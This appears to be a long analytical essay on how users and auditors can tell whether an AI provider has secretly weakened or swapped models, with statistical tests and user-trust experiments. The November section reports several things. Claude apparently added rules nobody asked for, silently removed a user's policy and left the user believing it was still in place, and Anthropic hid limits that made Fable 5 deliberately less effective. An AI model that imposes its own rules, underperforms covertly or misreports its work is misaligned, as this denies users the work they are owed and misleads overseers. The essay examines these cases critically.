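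Users had to decide whether to blame Claude Code or themselves. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely responsible. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at another AI company, complained that such responses "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". Others suspected that Anthropic was secretly rationing computing power.

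That suspicion had some basis. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, and it had intended the first two changes to make Claude Code faster or more efficient. But it attributed the decline to the specific faults it had described, and the timing alone doesn't establish that a shortage caused them.

Outside measurements did not settle whether Claude had got worse, either. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Another firm, Veracode, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. Nolan presents both findings as signs of decline, but a difference of one percentage point between two models is no evidence that either got worse.

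### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it would pass three kinds of request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8: those concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). It promised to tell users whenever it switched models.

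A fourth kind appeared only in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page report on Fable 5's safety and abilities. When people asked for help building the most advanced language models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective at the task without telling them. The company has since revised the card, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, in which Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

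Anthropic limited these requests and hid the limits for different reasons. It limited them because it feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it worried most about developers willing to break those terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that Anthropic also wanted to protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs on them.

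Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because a visible one has to withstand people probing it, and making it that robust takes time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as saying that a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target, which would let it release the model quickly while wrongly limiting very few requests.

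*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* similarly defends hiding the limit. Automated attacks try many versions of a request and keep those that get past a safeguard, and an answer that is only slightly worse gives an attacker little evidence of whether a version succeeded. Hiding the limit works because attackers don't know how good an honest answer would have been, but other users don't know that either. The essay also asks why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous.

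Some critics objected to the limits themselves. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

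The secrecy drew separate objections. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that because users can't report a mistaken limit they can't see, Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it correct earlier filters, and could gradually widen the limits without outsiders noticing. Many safety researchers work on problems close to advanced model development, and several told the essay's author that they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they couldn't tell whether the limits covered their research.

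On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that requests of the fourth kind would also go visibly to Opus 4.8, but it kept the restriction. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might now see more false alarms while the company refined its filters.

### How people learned of the limits

The published accounts trace the discovery to a passage in the system card, and none describes a user who had noticed weakened answers first. Willison, in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* places it on page 13.

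This doesn't prove that the limits were undetectable. They applied to few requests, and Anthropic announced their replacement after about a day, so hardly anyone had a chance to look for them. A cruder version might have been easier to detect. Anthropic reported that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and signs of apparent distress, and that the launched version did not increase those signs of distress.

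One anecdote suggests that users would have struggled to notice a decline. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* had asked about possible mathematical errors in a machine-learning paper, and under the new policy the request was passed to Opus 4.8. The commenter would not have known without the notice, because "the quality of work was high". However, the hidden limits may have affected answers differently from a switch to another model.

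The limits could still make people doubt answers that the limits had not affected. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.03%, they would have applied to about 3 requests in 10,000. If, say, 5% of the other requests led to disappointing answers for ordinary reasons, there would be about 500 such answers for every 3 limited ones. Someone asking for a recipe could safely dismiss a hidden limit as the cause, but a researcher whose work was close to what the limits covered could not, because the overall rate doesn't show how often they would apply to that person's requests.

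### Whether a published limit can still deceive

Anthropic hid the limits because they were harder to get around if users didn't know about them. A user who had not read the system card would naturally have taken a weakened answer for Claude's best effort. For that user, the limits fit the definition of deception used here, even if every sentence in the answer was true, because they would cause a false belief that served the company's aims. It is unclear how many people, if any, received such an answer before the policy changed.

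The main defence is that Anthropic published what it was doing. In a medical trial, patients may agree to take either a drug or a placebo without knowing which. Doctors don't deceive them by giving them the placebo, because the patients know they might get it. Similarly, someone who had read page 13 couldn't tell whether a particular answer was weaker than usual, but they had no false belief about the policy.

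Most users had not given this kind of informed agreement. Doctors running a trial explain the arrangement to each patient, whereas Anthropic put its explanation in a long technical report and left it out of the announcement. The announcement listed three kinds of restricted request and promised notice, so a reader could reasonably conclude that there were no others.

Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access version of the same model, made a related argument when Anthropic tested its views on the document that sets out how Claude should behave. It objected to relying on published norms that most users have not read, because "honesty-to-the-system is not honesty-to-the-person". It was not discussing the hidden limits, but the distinction applies to them too, because the policy was public yet hidden from most of the individuals it might affect.

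Publication was still valuable because a few expert readers found the passage within hours, and the reaction to it changed the policy for everyone, including people who would never open a system card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* calls Anthropic's reasons for the restriction legitimate and its initial approach a serious mistake. Outsiders could check the company's conduct against the card, which they could not do with Claude's answers. This protection depends on companies describing such policies accurately and on someone reading them.

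### The accusations of November

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced two new models on 9 November. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes a passage from this launch post in which Anthropic said it had limited some research skills during training. Fable 5.2 would be only about as good as another Claude model, Opus 5.5, at tasks such as improving the design of language models or optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic added that it did not alter these skills while people were using the model, and that it would visibly pass a small set of requests to Opus 5.

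This policy differed from the one in June. Fable 5.2 could answer every request as well as it was able, but Anthropic had made it less capable in some areas and had said so at launch. Users who saw only the answers could not tell whether a model lacked a skill or was deliberately underperforming.

On 24 November, startup founder Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models would "sabotage the work at every stage" of AI research. He had built an add-on that sent Claude's work to rival models instead. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that many Reddit users described similar experiences, and that some thought Anthropic had designed Claude to obstruct potential competitors.

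Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, more specifically accused Claude of silently adding rules to ignore users' preferences about skin tone and of sabotaging a model for estimating people's IQ. He posted what he described as evidence. In Pearl's summary, Claude seemed to agree to add a policy about race, removed it because of a rule it had made for itself, and did not report the removal.

Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus replied that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He said some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself" during long tasks. He added that users could ask Claude to review and remove such rules, and that Anthropic was trying to reduce the problem in future models.

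The public evidence did not establish sabotage. Breunig saw screenshots and personal accounts, but no complete records of what Claude had done and no repeatable experiments. He did find a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 scored below GLM-5.3, a rival model, but the training limits Anthropic had announced could also produce that result.

Breunig suggests a more ordinary explanation. Companies build models to work for long periods without asking questions, so the models make many decisions that users never requested. A user who dislikes those decisions may see incompetence or sabotage. In his experiments, Claude treated passing remarks as instructions and changed several settings at once without telling him. The problem largely disappeared when he told it to test one change at a time.

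Breunig had similar trouble with models from other companies and with models whose safety restrictions had been removed. This counts against sabotage as the explanation for failures like his, because a secret policy at Anthropic would not affect its competitors' models. A model sabotaging his experiments would also be unlikely to stop just because he asked it to be methodical. However, his experience is only one person's and can't show what happened at Kozloski's company.

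Overcaution would not rule out deception either. If Kozloski's account is accurate, Claude removed a policy and let him believe it was still in place. Training might have rewarded both caution and reports of successful work, as it may have rewarded other assistants for not mentioning obstacles. So Arbus could be right that the company did not train Claude to sabotage work, even if Claude misled a user.

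Outdated information added to the confusion. Arbus noted that people were sharing screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card. On 27 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden limits in the present tense, more than five months after Anthropic replaced them.

### Why Claude's own confession proves little

Schirano reported that when he confronted Claude, it would admit to a mistake but not explain it. That is not an admission of sabotage, and even a full confession would be weak evidence of it. Breunig observes that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for good decisions. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after the model has done excellent work.

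An assistant that tends to agree with its users will also tend to agree with their accusations. If innocent models apologise 95% of the time when accused, guilty models are at most about 1.05 times as likely to apologise (1 ÷ 0.95), even if they always do.

Claude may not know the answer either, because a model can't necessarily tell how its maker has trained or altered it. Its account of itself may come from what other people have written. Breunig quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2, in interviews about its own welfare, sometimes repeated wording from the internet almost exactly. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that Fable, when asked for its opinion of the June policy, searched the web first, and says that the articles it found probably influenced its reply. A model that reads accusations of sabotage online could similarly repeat them as a confession.

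A denial would be no more reliable, because a company that had trained a model to sabotage work could also train it to deny doing so. Questions are more useful when the user can check the answers. Breunig finds that asking a model why it did something often reveals a forgotten remark from much earlier in the conversation, which the user can look up. Similarly, Kozloski could ask Claude which rules it had added or removed and compare its answer with the saved files.

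### When trust decides

In all three episodes, a poor answer was weak evidence of what Anthropic had done, so users' conclusions depended heavily on how much they already trusted the company. Suppose one user thinks there is a 1% chance that Anthropic is secretly weakening its answers, and another thinks the chance is 40%. Both then receive a poor answer that is 1.33 times as likely if the company is weakening answers as if it is not (the ratio from the wide case of the small model). The first user's suspicion rises to 1.3% and the second's to 47%.

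Neither user has learned much, but they may act very differently. The first would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to think secret weakening was as likely as not, while the second would need a ratio of only 1.5. A user like the first might have put up with the March bug for weeks, assuming that the task was hard or the instructions poor. A user like the second might mistake a forgotten setting for a hidden policy.

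The complaints can't show how common each mistake was. People who failed to notice the March bug had no reason to write about it, so complacency goes unreported more often than suspicion. The distrustful users in November may also have been right in some cases they couldn't prove.

Their distrust was reasonable. In April, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later, it released a model that it intended to make less effective at some requests. Breunig attributes much of AI developers' distrust to that decision, and a careful user would have taken it into account.

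The same episode also gives some reason to believe the November denial. In June, Anthropic left the hidden limits out of its announcement but described them in the system card. By November, it had explicitly written that it did not alter research skills while people were using Fable 5.2. If it was secretly running a similar policy, that statement was a lie. The June episode showed that Anthropic was willing to hide a limit from the people using a model, but not that it was willing to lie about one.

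Excessive suspicion is as much a failure of vigilance as complacency. A scandal can make users quicker to suspect deception without making them better at telling deceptive answers from honest ones. In the wide case of the earlier model, a user suspicious enough to catch 63% of deceptive answers would also wrongly suspect 40% of honest ones. If 5% of sources were deceptive, about 12 in 13 suspicions would be mistaken. Users who act on mistaken suspicions may abandon a useful tool, or blame sabotage for a problem that clearer instructions would have solved.

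Mistaken accusations also make it harder for a company to recognise the justified ones. If users blame sabotage for every disappointing answer, the company will receive many complaints even when nothing has changed, and a real fault will increase the total by a smaller proportion. In April, Anthropic credited its eventual diagnosis to people who had sent feedback through the product or posted "specific, reproducible examples online". The company can test a reproducible example whether the person who sends it suspects a bug or sabotage. A user can gather stronger evidence by repeating a request many times and comparing the results statistically, as researchers do when they test whether a provider has changed a model.

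## Testing whether a provider serves the model it names

Many companies run AI models that others have published, such as Meta's Llama models, and charge for access. A provider could save money by secretly replacing the model a customer chose with a smaller one or a compressed copy. The customer would see only text, and language models give different answers to the same prompt by design, so one odd answer can't show that the provider has replaced or altered the model. Researchers therefore compare many answers.

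### How many answers a comparison needs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software then picks one at random, favouring high scores. A token *i* with score *z*ᵢ has probability

e^(*z*ᵢ ÷ *T*) ÷ (the sum of e^(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*) over all tokens *j*)

The temperature, *T*, sets how random the choice of token is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the highest-scoring token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the scores also fluctuate, partly because a server processes other people's requests at the same time.

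Suppose the model a provider names answers "tea" 60% of the time when asked to choose between tea and coffee, but the model it serves does so 40% of the time. An answer of "coffee" is then 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the provider has substituted the model than if it hasn't. That would raise a user's 5% suspicion of substitution to only about 7%.

A tester could instead collect *n* answers from each model and compare how often the answer is "tea". The expected difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the difference varies by chance, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n* + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ *n*).

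| Answers from each model | Standard error | Expected difference | Chance of detecting the substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.5 points | 1.3 standard errors | 25% |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 4.1 standard errors | 98% |

The last column assumes a test that wrongly flags an unchanged model 5% of the time. Few users would ask the same question 200 times, but ten people who each asked it 20 times could pool their answers if they all used the same prompt and settings. Most complaints about Claude in 2026 concerned different tasks, so nobody could pool them this way.

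Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the provider sends only 10% of requests to the other model, the share of "tea" answers falls from 60% to 58%. That drop is a tenth of the drop under full substitution, so the tester needs about a hundred times as many answers, roughly 20,000 from each source, to reach 4.1 standard errors again.

### Model Equality Testing

Real answers are longer than one word, and a tester doesn't know in advance which words will differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this situation. It compares answers from a trusted copy of the model, the reference, with answers from an endpoint, meaning a particular model as offered by a particular provider. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that

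π(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = π(*x*) × Q(*y* | *x*)

for every prompt *x* and answer *y*. Here π(*x*) is how often the tester uses prompt *x*, P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the reference gives answer *y* to it, and Q(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the endpoint.

The test measures the distance between the two sources with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[*k*(reference, reference)] + E[*k*(endpoint, endpoint)] − 2 × E[*k*(reference, endpoint)]

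The function *k*, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are, and E is the average over random pairs. The first term measures how similar the reference's answers are to one another, the second does the same for the endpoint's answers, and the third measures how similar the reference's answers are to the endpoint's. If both sources serve the same model, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

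In the tea example, *k* is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two answers from the same source match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two from different sources match with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08.

Long answers almost never match exactly, so this kernel would find few matches in a small sample. Gao and colleagues had more success with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. For instance, "Tea, please" and "Tea, thanks" have the same first five characters, including the space.

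Even two samples from the same model will differ a little, so the tester has to know how large an MMD could arise by chance. In a permutation test, the tester pools the answers to each prompt, randomly splits them into two new groups, and recalculates the MMD. After many repetitions, the tester rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce an MMD at least as large as the original.

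In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations were compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, and watermarking, which slightly changes a model's choice of words so that others can identify its text.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released. An audit of the most expensive endpoint cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

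The audit allowed for some legitimate variation. Providers commonly run models at either of two levels of numerical precision, so Gao and colleagues flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the model at both levels. But honest providers also vary in many other ways.

### Cheaper tests

Later tests need fewer answers or no trusted copy of the model. Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Chauvin and colleagues used these probabilities to monitor endpoints by sending the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring this way would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned these probabilities.

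In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes from text output alone. They search for prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost exactly tied. An unchanged model keeps giving both answers even at a temperature of zero, while a small change usually breaks the tie. Each check needs 15 answers, and hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for similar accuracy from the best text-only alternative.

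Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past behavior, so they need no reference. But they can't detect an endpoint that has served the wrong model from the start.

A tester without a copy of the model can check whether a reseller is serving it by comparing the reseller's answers with those from the model's maker. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five questions that ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters or colours. How often a model picks each option serves as a fingerprint, because the frequencies differ between models. The tester first records 5,000 answers from the maker, which cost $0.06 to $0.96 for four of the models. Each audit of a reseller then takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. For those four models, more than 99.5% of the audits correctly determined whether the reseller had replaced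 the model completely.

A programmer could therefore afford to test a reseller without help. But most people use chat apps, where they can't set the temperature or easily send hundreds of identical requests, so they depend on others to run the tests and publish the results.

Frequent testing of many endpoints can produce many false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, or over 4,500 comparisons a day. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise more than 200 false alarms a day even if no provider changed anything. They therefore reported a change only when the measured difference was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. This left 37 suspected changes, and they had no way to confirm how many were real.

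### Honest providers also differ from one another

Providers that run the model they name still choose their own temperature, penalties for repeated words, level of compression and standing instructions, and they often don't publish these choices. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared pairs of providers offering the same model. Their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different, and they attribute the differences to compression and low-level software. If differences are this common, a difference alone is poor evidence of dishonesty.

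Miao and colleagues found the same problem when they changed a model's settings without replacing it. A neutral standing instruction, a slightly different temperature or a shorter output limit often made their test flag GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models. Claude still passed at least 69% of audits after these changes. *AgentProv* (2026) likewise warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider because it added standing instructions.

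Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measured how much allowing for this variation weakens detection. They ran two open models under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and required each test to tolerate all of them. They then replaced 10% of an endpoint's short answers with another model's. With 200 requests, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and a later test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) never detected the substitution. The testers faced the knee patient's problem, in that raising the criterion enough to spare honest providers made them miss dishonest ones.

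Mei and colleagues' own test does better because it uses knowledge of how honest endpoints differ. A legitimate setting tends to shift all of an endpoint's answers together, while partial substitution adds a few answers that the named model would hardly ever write. The test works in three steps:

1. A trusted copy of the named model scores how surprising each answer is: *z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation.
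2. The tester finds the temperature at which these scores average about zero, which removes most of the shift caused by the provider's settings.
3. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than the legitimate configurations would normally produce.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% at 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues judged honest from documentation and a short check. With 200 requests, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one such case it detected nothing. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took a few minutes on a specialised chip, but it requires a copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude.

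A tester who underestimates the range of legitimate variation can wrongly flag honest providers. When Mei and colleagues removed repetition penalties from their list of legitimate configurations, the test in one set-up flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. With the penalties back on the list, the test flagged no honest endpoint in that set-up in more than 3.5% of audits.

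These results support the statistical part of the argument about legitimate variation. Not knowing how honest sources vary made it harder to identify dishonest ones, even for experts with hundreds of answers. The results don't show how ordinary users respond to this uncertainty.

### What a detected difference means

A difference can have an innocent cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* mentions infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks. A statistical test might have revealed the change sooner, but it would not have shown whether Anthropic intended it.

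The evidence of substitution is stronger for services that *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls shadow APIs. They resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the makers don't offer it, and don't document where their answers come from. The researchers found 17 in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check. At two of the services, for example, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the check wrongly flagged only 3% of honest endpoints, so false alarms are unlikely to explain eleven failures.

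A reseller that charges for GPT-5 and knowingly serves a cheaper model is deceiving its customers. But *Real Money, Fake Models* stresses that a fingerprint match doesn't prove which model is running or what the reseller intended, since its supplier might have switched the model.

Passing the fingerprint check doesn't guarantee good answers either. The check identified the model at all three shadow services as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their version scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, while Google's own scored about 84%.

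Closed models are harder to test because the only reference is usually the maker's own service. Miao and colleagues can test whether a reseller's Claude behaves like Anthropic's, but if Anthropic altered Claude for everyone, the two would still match. An outsider could compare the responses from Anthropic's service with its earlier ones, but a test that sends "x" or asks for a colour would probably miss a limit that applies only to certain requests, such as the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that outsiders typically see only a fixed user interface, which rules out many tests.

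A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the model it names. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid recognisable patterns, and Mei and colleagues used ordinary requests, many taken from real conversations.

### What providers would have to publish

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes has a documented explanation. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a newer one on 29 January.

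Even a published change can be disputed. In *Deprecations*, Together AI promises three days' notice before it redirects requests to an upgraded version of a model. It says it will not automatically redirect requests to a materially different model, because a silent redirect "would be misleading". The company describes its Mistral redirect as an upgrade within the "same lineage", but Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call the new model "entirely different". Judging by the two models' names, the new one is twice as large.

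Providers also follow different rules for redirecting requests from one model to another. Cloudflare announced in *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026) that it would automatically redirect requests for Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6, which costs more. Together AI's policy would forbid such a redirect if the price rose by more than 10%.

Many changes have no public explanation. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies they audited disclosed techniques that altered a model's answers.

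To make a detected difference interpretable, a provider would have to publish at least:

- a version identifier that changes whenever the model or its standing instructions do
- dated notices that say what changed and which customers it affects
- the default temperature, penalties and level of compression, and whether the provider adds instructions of its own
- the conditions under which it sends requests to another model, for example when its servers are overloaded

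Providers could also help by keeping old versions available for comparison. Together AI lets customers rent a dedicated copy of some models it has withdrawn from its shared service.

If honest providers announced their changes, an unannounced change would be stronger evidence of dishonesty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of dishonest providers make an unannounced change in a given year. If 40% of honest providers do too, dishonest providers are only twice as likely to make one, a likelihood ratio of 2. If honest providers announced nearly everything and only 4% made an unannounced change, the ratio would be 20.

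A dishonest provider could publish false notices, but outsiders could check some of them. If a provider announced a new temperature, testers with a copy of the model could run it at both temperatures and see whether the change accounts for the difference they measured. For a closed model, they would need the maker to keep the old version running.

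## Which displays help users catch wrong answers

Researchers auditing a provider can collect hundreds of answers, but someone using a chat app usually has one answer and whatever the screen shows beside it, such as an explanation, some links or a second answer. Experiments suggest that several of these additions raise or lower people's trust in an assistant whether it is right or wrong, and that fewer help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

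### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison. In the study, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", an invented AI assistant. Each question had two possible answers, as in "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" The researchers used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had got right.

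Theta answered four of each participant's eight questions correctly and four incorrectly. In each set of four, one answer came alone, one with an explanation, one with three clickable sources and one with both. Participants did not know how often Theta was wrong and got no feedback, and the researchers asked them not to search the web. ChatGPT wrote the explanations. The sources were real web pages, and most of their content was accurate.

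| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised agreement with both correct and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones. In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with correct ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of hard questions, on which the wrong answer often seemed more plausible. People who checked only surprising answers would therefore have checked wrong answers too rarely.

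An explanation comes from the same assistant as the answer, so users who don't know the subject have nothing new to compare the answer with. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations seldom improve decisions because they don't help people verify the answer. A source gives users an independent standard, so someone who doesn't know how much honest answers vary can still check an answer by opening a page of population figures and doing the division.

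The best display depends on how often the assistant is wrong. When Theta was wrong half the time, participants answered correctly 53% of the time with sources alone and 52% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted the same way, those figures would have been 69% and 74%. A company that measures only average accuracy would then add the explanation, even though users would accept more of the remaining errors.

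Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not have caused the whole difference.

Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a good sign, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers that lacked them. This rule fails if an assistant invents its references. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that an advanced model drafted without grounding in the literature, in which 44.5% of the references were fabricated. Experts often miss fabricated references too. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 77% of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission.

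Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which could have alerted users to the errors. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it did not.

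A contradiction can warn users even if they don't know how much honest answers vary, because two statements that can't both be true fall outside any range of honest answers. But Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. No explanation of a correct answer contained a contradiction, so we can't tell whether people would have rejected correct answers too. Training on human approval may also make contradictions rarer, as it did for the reading model that stopped defending two answers at once.

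### Several answers at once

Showing several answers may not reveal how much good answers vary, because when two answers disagree, one may be wrong, or the question may have more than one good answer. Many differences also don't matter. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son et al., 2024) compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT responses to the same or similar prompts and found that the most common difference was in wording alone.

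They then asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants guessed, read one to three AI-written passages, and answered again. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. When every passage named the same country, 54 of the 57 people who had guessed differently switched to it, including 18 of the 19 who had been right at first.

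When three passages split two to one, people resisted the majority more, but about equally whether it was right or wrong. Of those whose first guess differed from the majority, 27 of 38 (71%) switched when the majority was right, and 11 of 16 (69%) when it was wrong. These groups are small, but larger experiments had similar results.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had 260 people predict from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Participants got advice from one, three or five AI models, each of which was right in 70% of cases. The table shows the results with three models when a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

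| Task | Switched to a correct majority, models unanimous | Same, models split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, models unanimous | Same, models split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When the models disagreed, people were less likely to follow a wrong majority, but also less likely to follow a correct one. In two of the three tasks, people were still more accurate overall with advice from three models than with advice from one. Using five models did not improve accuracy further, and when the five split three to two, people were no more accurate after reading the advice than before.

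People can also treat agreement as evidence when it isn't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined an assessment based on photos with one based on specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence that the advice was right.

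Participants who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more, but seeing them disagree did not change participants' decisions. Mishra and colleagues recommend telling users what a disagreement means for the system's reliability, information that users lack if they don't know how much variation is normal.

A second AI opinion can also make people more likely to keep their own wrong answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from two AI systems. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate at which teams failed to adopt correct AI advice rose to 64.5%.

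### A proposal for stating the range

An assistant could instead say directly how far competent answers differ. The design below is a proposal, and no known experiment has tested it.

Suppose the knee patient asks an assistant about Dr Ames's advice to have surgery. The assistant would give its own recommendation and also fill in four parts. The medical details here are invented.

| Part of the answer | What the assistant might write |
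|---|---|
| What is settled | Exercises help many people with this injury, and waiting three months does no lasting harm. |
| What guidelines accept | Three months of exercises for anyone, or an immediate operation if the knee locks. |
| What would fall outside them | An immediate operation on a knee that does not lock. |
| Where to confirm this | Section 4 of the national guideline, or a physiotherapist with no connection to the clinic. |

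Good doctors differ on whether surgery is wise, and the patient can't judge that herself. The third part of the answer replaces that question with one she can answer, which is whether her knee locks.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose several similar features for AI systems that gather, judge and pass on knowledge with little supervision. They want these systems to separate established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, to explain why experts disagree, and to be able to state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. They also suggest that the screen could mark how certain each statement is.

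In the wide case of the earlier model, one surprising recommendation raised the patient's suspicion from 5% to only 7%. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 3% of honest recommendations and 40% of deceptive ones fall outside the guideline. A recommendation outside it then has a likelihood ratio of about 13 and raises her suspicion from 5% to 41%. She can also worry less about surprising advice that falls within the guideline.

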